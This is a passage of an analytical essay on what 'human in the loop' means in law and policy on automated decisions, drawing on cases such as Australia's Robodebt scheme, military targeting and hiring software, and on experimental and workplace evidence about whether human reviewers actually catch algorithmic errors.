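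One example is the risk scores that American courts use when deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The designer of such a tool might guarantee that, with certain thresholds, racial disparities will stay below a stated figure. But in most places the score goes to a judge as a recommendation, and judges follow it inconsistently. Suppose the tool marks 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants as high risk. If judges detain only the defendants marked high risk, and all of them, they detain the two groups at the same rate. If they instead overrule the tool for half of the white defendants it marks and none of the Black ones, they detain 30% of Black defendants and 15% of white defendants, so the guarantee no longer limits the disparity even though the tool hasn't changed.

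The designers in this example forgot about the judge, who is the person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues accuse regulators of the opposite mistake, overlooking the designers. In both cases, people who specialise in one part of a system tend to treat that part as the whole system.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver studied people who build such software. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (2018), he advises researchers who can't see a human in the loop to look for a bigger loop. Behind an algorithm's decision he found many human decisions, such as a manager's view that a certain error rate was acceptable, or a preference for one data source over another. Quartz's *The biggest buzzword in Silicon Valley doesn't make any sense* quotes him as saying that, in the meetings he attended, "algorithms" could include "teams of people and their decisions".

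Enlarging the loop until it contains somebody is good advice for an anthropologist, who wants to find the people. It is less useful to a regulator, because a large enough loop always contains somebody, and finding a person this way doesn't show that she had much effect on the outcome.

### How the answer depends on the task

Crootof and colleagues use lifts to show that whether a human is in the loop can depend on how somebody describes the task. Lifts once had operators, and now passengers press the buttons. If the task is to move the lift to whichever floor a passenger requests, no human has been in the loop since the operators left. If the task also includes deciding when to call the lift and where to go, the passenger does most of the thinking and the machine carries out her instructions.

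The example comes from Jones, who explains it with a model that divides a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A lift automates only the last stage. A weather app collects and analyses information but leaves a person to decide whether to walk or take the bus.

The choice of description could greatly change what a law requires of the same lift. If a law required a human in the loop of every lift, every building would already comply under the wide description because passengers choose their floors, but under the narrow one, owners would have to hire operators again.

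An employer can similarly describe its hiring as software rejecting an applicant or as people running a search. A law that requires a human in the loop therefore has to specify the task as well as the human involved in it.

Crootof and colleagues write that a self-driving vehicle belongs to a larger system with many humans in the loop, each a potential target for regulators. They count the engineers who design the software, set its confidence thresholds and decide how much risk it should tolerate. They also count the insurers who judge the vehicle safer than a human driver in some conditions, the transport company that orders its truck drivers to use it, and the inspectors who study crashes and suggest improvements. They include the city officials who plan signs, bike lanes and one-way streets, and even former truck drivers who form a union or leave for a company that respects their expertise.

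The list is persuasive about who has influence, but too broad as a guide to regulation. An engineer who sets a confidence threshold may in effect decide how sure the software must be that it has seen a pedestrian before it brakes. A city official who moves a bike lane affects the same vehicle, but she also affects every other driver on the street, as she would have before automation. It makes sense to give the engineer duties concerning automated driving, but giving them to the official too would extend the regulation of automation to town planning. The three professors' phrase "potential target" is cautious, but they don't explain here how a regulator should choose among the targets.

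### Workers nobody sees and clerks who can't decide

Some people work on individual cases but go unnoticed. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. They use "faux automation" for systems that seem to run by themselves but rely on people behind the scenes.

The Kiwibot, a small wheeled robot that delivered food around the Berkeley campus of the University of California, was sent directions every five to ten seconds by workers in Colombia who earned less than two dollars an hour. Google's Duplex, which telephoned restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings in a voice designed to sound human, also relied on people. Google told the *New York Times* in 2019 that a person started about 25% of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of those the machine had started. A person therefore took part in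 roughly 36% of all calls.

These workers are a poor example of people whom the single-decision definition leaves out, because many of them meet it. A worker who steers a robot around a corner takes part in that particular decision, so a regulator who applied the definition would count her if the regulator knew she existed. The way the company presents its product keeps her out of sight. A duty to disclose who does the work would help with that, but a wider definition wouldn't.

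Other hidden workers do fall outside the definition. Amazon's staff listened to recordings from its Alexa speakers to improve the software, which affected how it would treat later requests but not the one they were hearing. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also describe the company Captricity, whose workers prepared images of US campaign finance records for automated processing and caused widespread errors by mislabelling some of them. Someone who noticed a wrong figure in such a record might reasonably blame the software and ask for a person to check it, even though a person had made the mistake.

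Errors are harder to correct when people mistake human decisions for automated ones. Social media users who believe that software removed their posts may complain about automation, although human moderators do much of the work. The moderators may need clearer rules, more time or better pay, and complaints about software won't get them any of these. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that more automation might be the right remedy in some of these cases.

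Conversely, a process can seem to involve human judgment when it doesn't. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this "skeuomorphic humanity", after the skeuomorph, a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Their example is a clerk at an American vehicle licensing office who turns a driver away because her proof of insurance is on her phone and not on paper. The clerk may be sympathetic but has no authority to make an exception. Because the clerk's presence suggests that a good argument might change the result, the driver wastes effort trying to persuade someone who can't help.

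Whether this clerk is in the loop depends on the definition. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues exclude her because she has no meaningful influence, while Crootof and colleagues could include her because she puts an individual decision into effect. Neither definition counts the person who wrote the rule about paper certificates, who had far more influence over the driver's case than the clerk did.

### What regulators can miss

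Crootof and colleagues name several problems with concentrating on the person in the loop, apart from the gap left when Article 22 covers only the last step of a process. One is that regulators see fewer places to intervene. If they notice only the recruiter, the obvious remedies are to train her, test her or give her more time. But her effect on the results is limited by her abilities, her resources and what the software lets her do.

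Suppose the hiring software marks down career breaks, and 100 of the 1,000 applicants have had one. If the recruiter reviews 50 files chosen at random, she will see about five of those 100 people. Even if she treats all five fairly, the other 95 will not benefit. The developer could help all 100 by retraining the software, but a regulator who thinks only about the quality of the recruiter's review might never consider that option.

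The other drawback is political, because lawmakers can appear to act on automated decisions while leaving alone the organisations that design and use the systems. A rule that somebody must review each rejection is easy to explain to voters and may cost the developer nothing.

This second claim is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe the law that a legislature would have passed instead. Colorado kept a right to human review while repealing duties of care, which fits the claim fairly well. But the legislators may have thought those duties too expensive, and might have repealed them even without a right of review to offer in their place.

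### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the critics' argument because a public inquiry established in detail who had decided what. The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023.

The Australian government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed their income over longer periods, often a whole year. Its scheme spread that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported at the time. This method, called income averaging, works only for people with steady earnings, and people who claim benefits often have irregular earnings.

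Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging spreads her income over the year's 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000. The government demanded money from her unless she could disprove this, perhaps with payslips that were several years old.

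Officials previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand. By the end of 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them.

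The system calculated many of these debts with humans off the loop, and the single-decision definition would have correctly identified that. A law like Article 22 would probably have applied, because a debt to the government is plainly a legal effect. A regulator who looked only at individual decisions would therefore still have seen something wrong with Robodebt, which counts against the critics.

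It is much less clear that such a regulator would have chosen the right remedy. In the scheme's first year, from July 2015, officials still processed cases by hand, and they used averaging when people didn't supply better records. Debts based only on averaging were as unlawful with a human in the loop as they were when the computer produced them later. An official who carefully followed her instructions would have divided the same income by the same number of fortnights as the computer did later. To protect people, she would have had to reject the method, and she had no authority to do that. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was treating people wrongly, but the scheme continued for more than two years.

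The Royal Commission traced the main decisions to people who never handled an individual debt. Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not explain that the scheme depended on averaging, and it stated that no change in the law was necessary. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask the obvious questions. Morrison rejected that finding. The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that averaging was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019.

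These findings support Crootof and colleagues' main point. The choices that harmed hundreds of thousands of people came before any individual decision, and a human reviewer at the end would have achieved little without the power to question the formula. But the findings also narrow the claim. The Commission identified a fairly small number of responsible ministers, senior officials and lawyers, rather than spreading responsibility across everyone involved, and it could do so because it had the power to demand documents and testimony. The technology was not the main problem either, since averaging only requires division. Staff with calculators could have carried out the same unlawful policy, although probably not at 20,000 letters a week.

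### Who is in the loop when a weapon strikes?

Definitions matter more in war because nobody can reverse the outcome. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, took part in the international debate about limits on autonomous weapons. Crootof and colleagues quote its view that a definition should focus on "autonomy in the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets". A weapon would not count as autonomous just because it can move or navigate by itself.

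Crootof and colleagues object that defining the loop by a single decision makes it very small. Suppose software analyses satellite images and recommends a building as a target, and an officer approves the strike. Under this definition, the weapon isn't autonomous, because the officer selects and attacks the target. The definition leaves out the people who trained the software, decided to use it or kept its maps up to date, although a mistake by any of them could kill people in the building.

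In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 civilians, even though people controlled both critical functions. According to Jones, the ship's automated radar system, which its designers had built to detect Soviet bombers, at first identified the airliner as an enemy, and nobody in the crew was willing to challenge it. The US Navy's investigation put more of the blame on the crew, finding that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. If Jones is right, the designers' assumptions about likely targets deserve much of the attention. The Navy's findings instead place the failure mostly inside the loop, where someone using a narrow definition would look first, though a clearer display might still have helped.

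Accounts of a more recent strike are still in dispute. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

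Maven reportedly used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that month that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If he is right about the final decision, there was a human in the loop at Minab, but that alone explains very little about the strike. If the reports of outdated intelligence are also right, the important failure may have been that nobody had updated a record or acted on a warning. The person who approved the strike may have seen a target that looked legitimate. More than 1,000 targets in a day also averages at least one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked at once, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, but whoever set that pace influenced how carefully others could check. The case illustrates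 the critics' argument but can't confirm it until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

The Red Cross has a reasonable answer to Crootof and colleagues. It wanted a definition that would identify the weapons in need of special rules, and including every weapon with automated navigation would have covered many missiles that nobody proposed to restrict. The laws of war also apply to people outside the final step. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. A planner who relied on an old map could therefore have broken the law without being in the loop. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a general duty to take precautions. The Red Cross's narrow definition does limit the debate about autonomous weapons, as Crootof and colleagues object,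 but it doesn't remove the planners' other duties.

### The case for a narrow definition

Four replies to the "humans are everywhere" argument deserve an answer. Two are that a narrow definition identifies a particular person and gives people somebody to turn to. The other two are that a wide definition would leave nobody responsible and would make the phrase "in the loop" useless.

A regulator can find the recruiter, ask what she saw and check whether she had the authority to change the result. Finding out who chose a training set several years ago is much harder. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, notes that some scholars also want humans in control because liability rules require a human to hold responsible. Koulu herself thinks the EU relies too much on human control. In Robodebt, the officials who sent letters and answered telephones were the easiest to identify but had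 the least power over the scheme, which suggests that being easy to find is a poor test of who matters most.

The second reply is stronger. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that people shape every technical system, but find it hard to draw useful distinctions on that basis. They therefore focus on the automated part of the system, the human who can influence the outcome of a case, and the person whom that outcome affects. They leave out coding, product design and the training of the software because they want to know what the system does to a specific person, though they don't consider this work unimportant.

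A rejected job applicant needs somebody who can act on her case. She can ask a recruiter to look again at her CV, but the engineer who chose the training data doesn't know her and can't offer her the job. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, accepts that automated decisions are socio-technical, and argues that this is why people need to take a meaningful part in them. One of her examples is the Swedish town of Trelleborg, which automated decisions on welfare benefits. She points out that the data behind such a system may be incomplete or wrong, and a human who can intervene could correct it for the person concerned.

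Neither the town of Trelleborg nor the company that built its system explained satisfactorily how the system reached its decisions, and the town called the source code a trade secret. A journalist had to go to court to establish that the code was a public document. An official can correct one claimant's record without the code, but anyone who wants to know how the system treats all claimants probably needs it.

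Robodebt gives clearer evidence of both the value and the limits of individual review. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Carney had the authority, competence and information that European regulators would want in a reviewer, and the people who had appealed won. But the government neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't easily learn about them. The second reply therefore supports keeping a person in the loop, but it doesn't justify regulating only that person, because a reviewer can cancel individual debts while the formula keeps producing more.

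Koulu also reports the philosopher John Danaher's broader argument that legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it. This is a good reason to object to systems that nobody can follow, but it doesn't favour the narrow definition. Claimants who helped to decide how the state calculates their debts would also be taking part, perhaps in a more important way than a clerk who approves each calculation.

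The third reply is that if everyone is in the loop, everyone can blame somebody else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. The developer blames the employer's data, the employer blames the developer's software, and each may be partly right. The long list of people around the self-driving vehicle is open to this objection because it doesn't rank them by importance.

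The third reply is a good warning against vague lists, but careful drafting can deal with that problem without limiting the law to one person. A legislature can give different people specific duties, as Canada does by making one official responsible for compliance and requiring another to approve a high-impact system. The Royal Commission also named individuals in a scheme that involved thousands of staff. It helps to ask who could have changed the outcome for many people, and who knew or should have known that it was wrong. In Robodebt, the senior officials who had seen the legal advice meet both conditions, and most of the staff who sent letters meet neither.

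The last reply is almost entirely right. If every system contains humans and all of them are "in the loop", the phrase no longer distinguishes one system from another. A benefits office where software refuses every late claim would be in the same category as one where an official reads each claim and asks why it was late. That difference matters to claimants, particularly those who were in hospital when the deadline passed. The law needs a way to describe it, and the single-decision definition does so reasonably well.

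Crootof and colleagues partly concede this. They write that it can be useful to concentrate on one regulatory subject at the expense of others, and they object mainly to lawmakers who do so "implicitly and unthinkingly". Their argument is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how regulators use the definition than as a reason to change what "in the loop" means. Humans are off the loop in the office that refuses every late claim, but that does not mean nobody decided to refuse the claimant who was in hospital. An official chose a deadline without exceptions and could have included an exception that covered her.

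## Does a person in the loop catch the machine's errors?

A person in the loop usually catches some of the machine's errors, but she also overturns some correct decisions and can add more errors than she removes. An official who reads every late benefit claim might notice that a claimant was in hospital when the deadline passed, but she might also misread a date and refuse someone who had applied in time. Whether her review helps depends on how often she does each and on how many mistakes the software made.

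### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Suppose software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer checks all of them, catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. The errors that remain are the ones she missed and the ones she made, so the final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If hiring software decides 10,000 applications and is wrong about 2% of them, it makes 200 errors. A recruiter who corrects half of these leaves 100. If she also overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 294 new errors, and the total rises to 394, nearly twice as many as the software made alone.

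Review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. It is more likely to help when the software is often wrong, because the reviewer has more errors to correct and fewer correct decisions to overturn. With software that is wrong 2% of the time, the recruiter has to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If she catches half the errors, her review increases the total once she overturns more than about 1% of the correct decisions. With software that is wrong 20% of the time, she has to be more than four times as likely, and the same recruiter would reduce 2,000 errors to 1,240.

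People sometimes overturn correct decisions for reasons unrelated to the case. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile court judges who, on average, gave harsher sentences in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. If a system made 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, a recruiter who overturned 10% of the decisions at random would correct about 20 errors and add about 980, for a total of 1,160. A recruiter who approved everything unread would add no errors, but would leave the original 200 in place and give wrongly rejected applicants no protection.

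The formula counts every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. The recruiter in the first example prevents 100 errors and creates 294, so her review is still worthwhile if each error she prevents is at least three times as harmful as each one she creates. That could easily be true in medicine. The EDPS compares a bank that flags a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a hospital that fails to detect breast cancer. Using the formula also requires knowing which decisions were right, which people rarely know in hiring.

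A reviewer can do better by checking only doubtful cases. Suppose the hiring software can flag 500 applications as doubtful, and half of its 200 errors are among them. If the recruiter reviews only those 500, she catches 50 errors and wrongly overturns 12 of the 400 correct decisions. Total errors fall to 162, with a twentieth of the work. This depends on the software flagging the right cases, which the EDPS warns against assuming. Many systems can't reliably detect their own limits, and one that does detect uncertainty may still carry on unless its designers gave it a way to hand over to a person.

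### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers often add a person because people and machines are good at different things. Crootof and colleagues call the assumption behind this the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, in which the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what humans and machines each do best. Engineers later shortened the idea to "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At".

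Such lists are partly true. Software can weigh more information than a person, works much faster and gives the same answer to the same inputs. But it can fail when a case differs slightly from those its developers prepared it for, and it misses things that people know but rarely write down. People can bend a rule when it makes no sense and cope with a situation they have never seen. They are also slow, inconsistent and easily tired.

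Crootof and colleagues argue that adding a person to an automated system creates a new system with faults that neither part had alone, and that it can easily produce "the worst of both worlds" instead of combining their strengths. The reviewer can slow down the software, and her prejudices can make its results less consistent, while the pace of its output can leave her too little time to consider anyone's circumstances.

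One cause is that automation gives people new work, which they often do badly. A recruiter who used to read applications now watches a screen for occasional mistakes, and people are poor at staying alert for rare events. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose job was to supervise it, was watching television on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber's design had not done enough to keep drivers attentive.

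Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983. Organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Her argument is most convincing for fast industrial processes, where nobody can repeat the computer's calculations in time. A recruiter, by contrast, can read a CV herself if her employer gives her enough time.

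Reviewers may also depend on the machine for the information they need to correct it. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down after staff took mistaken actions that uncovered its core. An instrument had shown an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the core. A recruiter who sees only a score and a summary is in a similar position. If the software misread the CV, the summary will probably repeat the mistake.

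Some combinations of person and machine do work. At least for some years, teams of a person and a computer beat both the best human players and the best programs at chess. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, argues that AI which supports human judgement gives better results than either alone. The MABA-MABA argument is compatible with this, but it does mean that whoever adds a reviewer needs evidence that the reviewer improves that particular system.

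### What oversight policies expect of people

Governments have seldom had evidence on whether human overseers catch an algorithm's errors. Green (2021) surveyed more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions. Some prohibit decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, some emphasise that officials need discretion to deal with its errors, and some require "meaningful" oversight.

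Green argues that all three approaches depend on people doing something they generally can't. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions may require very little of the person involved, depending on how regulators interpret it. Policies that protect discretion rely on officials to use it to correct errors, but officials can just as easily use it to overrule good advice. A demand for "meaningful" oversight sets a higher standard but doesn't make people able to meet it.

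The research behind this argument covers several failures. Some reviewers rubber-stamp, and others defer too much because of automation bias. Skills fade when people stop practising them. People may also accept an algorithm's advice for some groups and reject it for others, so their overrides introduce bias of their own. Simple warnings seem to do little to prevent these failures. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača in which warnings about an algorithm's limitations, of the kind Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires when judges see risk scores, had only limited effects. This suggests that the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias may also have little effect.

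Green's other objection is that oversight policies create a false sense of security. If officials believe that a person will catch the mistakes, they may approve a faulty algorithm they would otherwise reject. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, fits this well. The EDPS reports that a number of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect and that its providers relied on oncologists to notice. Many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. It is harder to prove that governments would have refused particular systems if no law had offered them a human reviewer, and the survey of policies can't show it.

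Green concludes that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. The survey dates from 2021 and was last revised in October 2022, so it came before the final AI Act and the largest reviews of the experimental evidence.

### What the experiments found

The most thorough of those reviews, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. Its search produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the criteria. These reported 106 experiments and 370 separate measurements of how well the combination performed.

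On average, the human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages as a fraction of the usual spread in the results. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though statisticians would call the effect small. If results followed a bell curve, the average combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of results from the better party working alone.

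The combinations did do better than people without AI. These findings are compatible. If recruiters judge 70% of applications correctly, the software 80% and the two together 76%, the combination is more accurate than the recruiters alone but less accurate than the software alone. Someone deciding whether to buy the software will care about the first comparison, but a lawmaker deciding whether to require a reviewer should care more about the second.

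Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI brought gains when people alone outperformed the AI and losses when the AI alone outperformed people. They also found losses in decision-making tasks and better results in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Both findings are discouraging for laws on automated decisions, because the systems those laws cover make decisions, and organisations usually adopt such systems believing that they outperform staff.

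These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the evidence with a meta-analysis carried out by AI agents with minimal human involvement. Following a protocol registered in advance, the agents find and screen new papers, extract the results and add them to the total. In October 2026 it put the gap between human-AI combinations and the better of human or AI alone at −0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the gap may not have grown, but there is no sign that it has closed.

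Neither meta-analysis tests exactly what the law requires a reviewer to do. Both average performance over ordinary tasks, whereas a legal safeguard may exist to catch one serious error in a thousand. A participant who has only the same information as the software also has little to add, but a recruiter may phone an applicant and learn that a gap in her employment was parental leave. Still, the results are strong evidence against requiring a reviewer merely because two judgements seem safer than one.

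In a 2023 mammogram study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the machine is wrong. They gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the 50 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but even the experts assessed more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital would not tolerate such a high error rate, and radiologists who meet an error only once in several hundred cases may be less alert.

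The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some made decisions without AI, and others received recommendations from one of two AI systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

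This is close to the worst case in the error formula, where the reviewer is as likely to overturn a good recommendation as a bad one. It is also more serious than the mammogram finding. The radiologists wanted to find cancer and were misled, so better information might help them. But more time or a clearer screen won't necessarily change the minds of recruiters who overlook discrimination because they think the company prefers a certain kind of applicant.

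### What reviewers do at work

Evidence from workplaces is more mixed. The best-known success comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which to investigate. A tool gives each case a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in a 2020 paper, which Green cites, that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

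Nobody had told the staff which scores were faulty. They had their own sources of information, the call itself and the family's records, and judging such calls was already their profession. Most reviewers work under worse conditions. The staff didn't catch every wrong score, but they could tell wrong scores from right ones, which the professionals in the European experiment apparently couldn't do with unfair recommendations.

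Human review helped a great deal in Michigan but still wasn't good enough. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. The system accused people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed.

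The two groups of cases may have differed, so the audit doesn't measure exactly what the reviewers achieved. But if the reviewers had received the same mixture, with 93 false accusations and 7 true ones in every hundred, they would have had to dismiss about 87 of the false ones and keep all 7 true ones to reach an error rate of 44%. They would have caught 94% of the errors and still accused nearly as many innocent people as guilty ones. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but repairing or abandoning the software would have mattered more.

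*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines consumer loans of up to about €1 million in Germany. It draws on a discussion with 13 experts, followed by interviews with 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' systems use fixed rules to give each application a green, yellow or red light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system can't reach a clear answer, so a risk analyst examines the application and can decide largely independently of the recommendation. The banks thus review doubtful cases most thoroughly, which the arithmetic supports.

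Staff can also bypass the system when its categories don't fit. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would comfortably cover the gap, but the software classified him as having no income. In another case, an employee processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. Most people would want a reviewer to catch errors like these, and she can do so because she knows facts the form doesn't record.

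The same freedom can hurt applicants. An adviser told the researchers about colleagues who refuse a sound business because another company in its sector once defaulted. A financial researcher described a lender that turns down loans when an employee has a bad feeling about an application that otherwise looks good. *Crediting Humans* offers evidence of how reviewers can help, but it didn't measure outcomes, so it can't show how often they do or whether the good exceptions outnumber the bad ones. People who work in lending also have an obvious reason to say it needs people.

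British employers seem to direct their attention less usefully. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings from over 30 employers, describes a recruitment tool that also sorts people into red, amber and green. The manager is trained to review every score, but he looks first at the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

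The German analyst reviews the cases the software can't decide, while the British manager reviews candidates it has already rated well. His review may screen out some unsuitable candidates before interview. But it does almost nothing for a good candidate whom the software wrongly marked red, although she has the most reason to want a human reviewer. The ICO studied procedures rather than outcomes, so it doesn't know how many such candidates there were.

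Employers told the ICO that they used automated tools to save time where many people apply. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 junior posts. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 500 hours, or roughly three months of one recruiter's time. The company assesses candidates' personality traits, which it believes lets recruiters judge people without relevant experience fairly. The ICO found a tension between saving time and real human involvement in each decision, and it was strongest when employers rejected people.

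Organisations describe their oversight more favourably in surveys. According to government research that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking and only 2% report no oversight. The survey covers many uses of AI besides hiring, so it doesn't contradict what the ICO saw. The manager who glances at red candidates would probably also say that he checks the outputs, and his training materials would be consistent with that answer.

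The most extreme report of hasty review comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Software had flagged treatments that didn't match the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches.

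Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that doctors withheld care, but patients may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's reply also doesn't explain what the doctors contributed. Most of the refusals may have been correct, since a mismatch of codes can be easy to verify, but if any were wrong, nobody could have discovered why in 1.2 seconds.

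### The conditions under which review works

These cases differ in what the reviewers knew, how long they had and what their employers wanted from them. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight lists twelve common but false assumptions, most about these conditions. The table groups the assumptions by what a reviewer needs.

| What review needs | Assumptions that the EDPS considers false |
|---|---|
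| A system that is sound to begin with | It will operate only in expected conditions; it will hand unusual cases to a person; human oversight can make up for its shortcomings |
| Time and attention | Operators are able to do the task |
| Information and training | Operators know what to do; transparency and explanations improve oversight |
| Authority and a way to use it | Operators have the authority to decide; they have suitable means to override the system |
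| Independent judgement | Automation doesn't influence human judgement; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; people and machines work better together |
| The right aims | Operators will want to reduce the risks to the people affected |

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS points out that checking whether a photograph shows somebody driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Similarly, a recruiter can confirm in seconds that an applicant lacks a nursing licence, but needs longer to judge whether an applicant is persevering. A single minimum time for every review would therefore waste effort on easy cases and still allow too little time for hard ones. Time pressure also makes automation bias worse, because a hurried reviewer is less likely to look for evidence against the machine's answer.

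Reviewers need to understand the system as well as the case. Some of the German bank staff who used the lending software every day called it AI, although it followed fairly simple rules that their managers had set. Züger and colleagues found that even experts sometimes greatly overestimated what such systems could do. A reviewer who believes that the software has learned from millions of loans will hesitate much more to overrule it than one who knows that it only found the income box empty.

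The evidence is inconsistent on whether people catch more errors when the system explains its recommendations. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from software. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations can reduce automation bias, particularly when the task is hard and the explanation is simple.

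Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants in most of the experiments received no feedback on whether their decisions were right. When participants received both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, but with explanations and no feedback they tended to do worse. An explanation may make a recommendation more convincing until people have seen some convincing explanations turn out to be wrong.

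The reanalysis compares experiments that differed in many other ways, and its conclusions are tentative. If they hold, they also suggest that the experiments underestimate what trained reviewers could achieve. But many reviewers get less feedback at work than the experiments could have given participants. A lender, for example, learns which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

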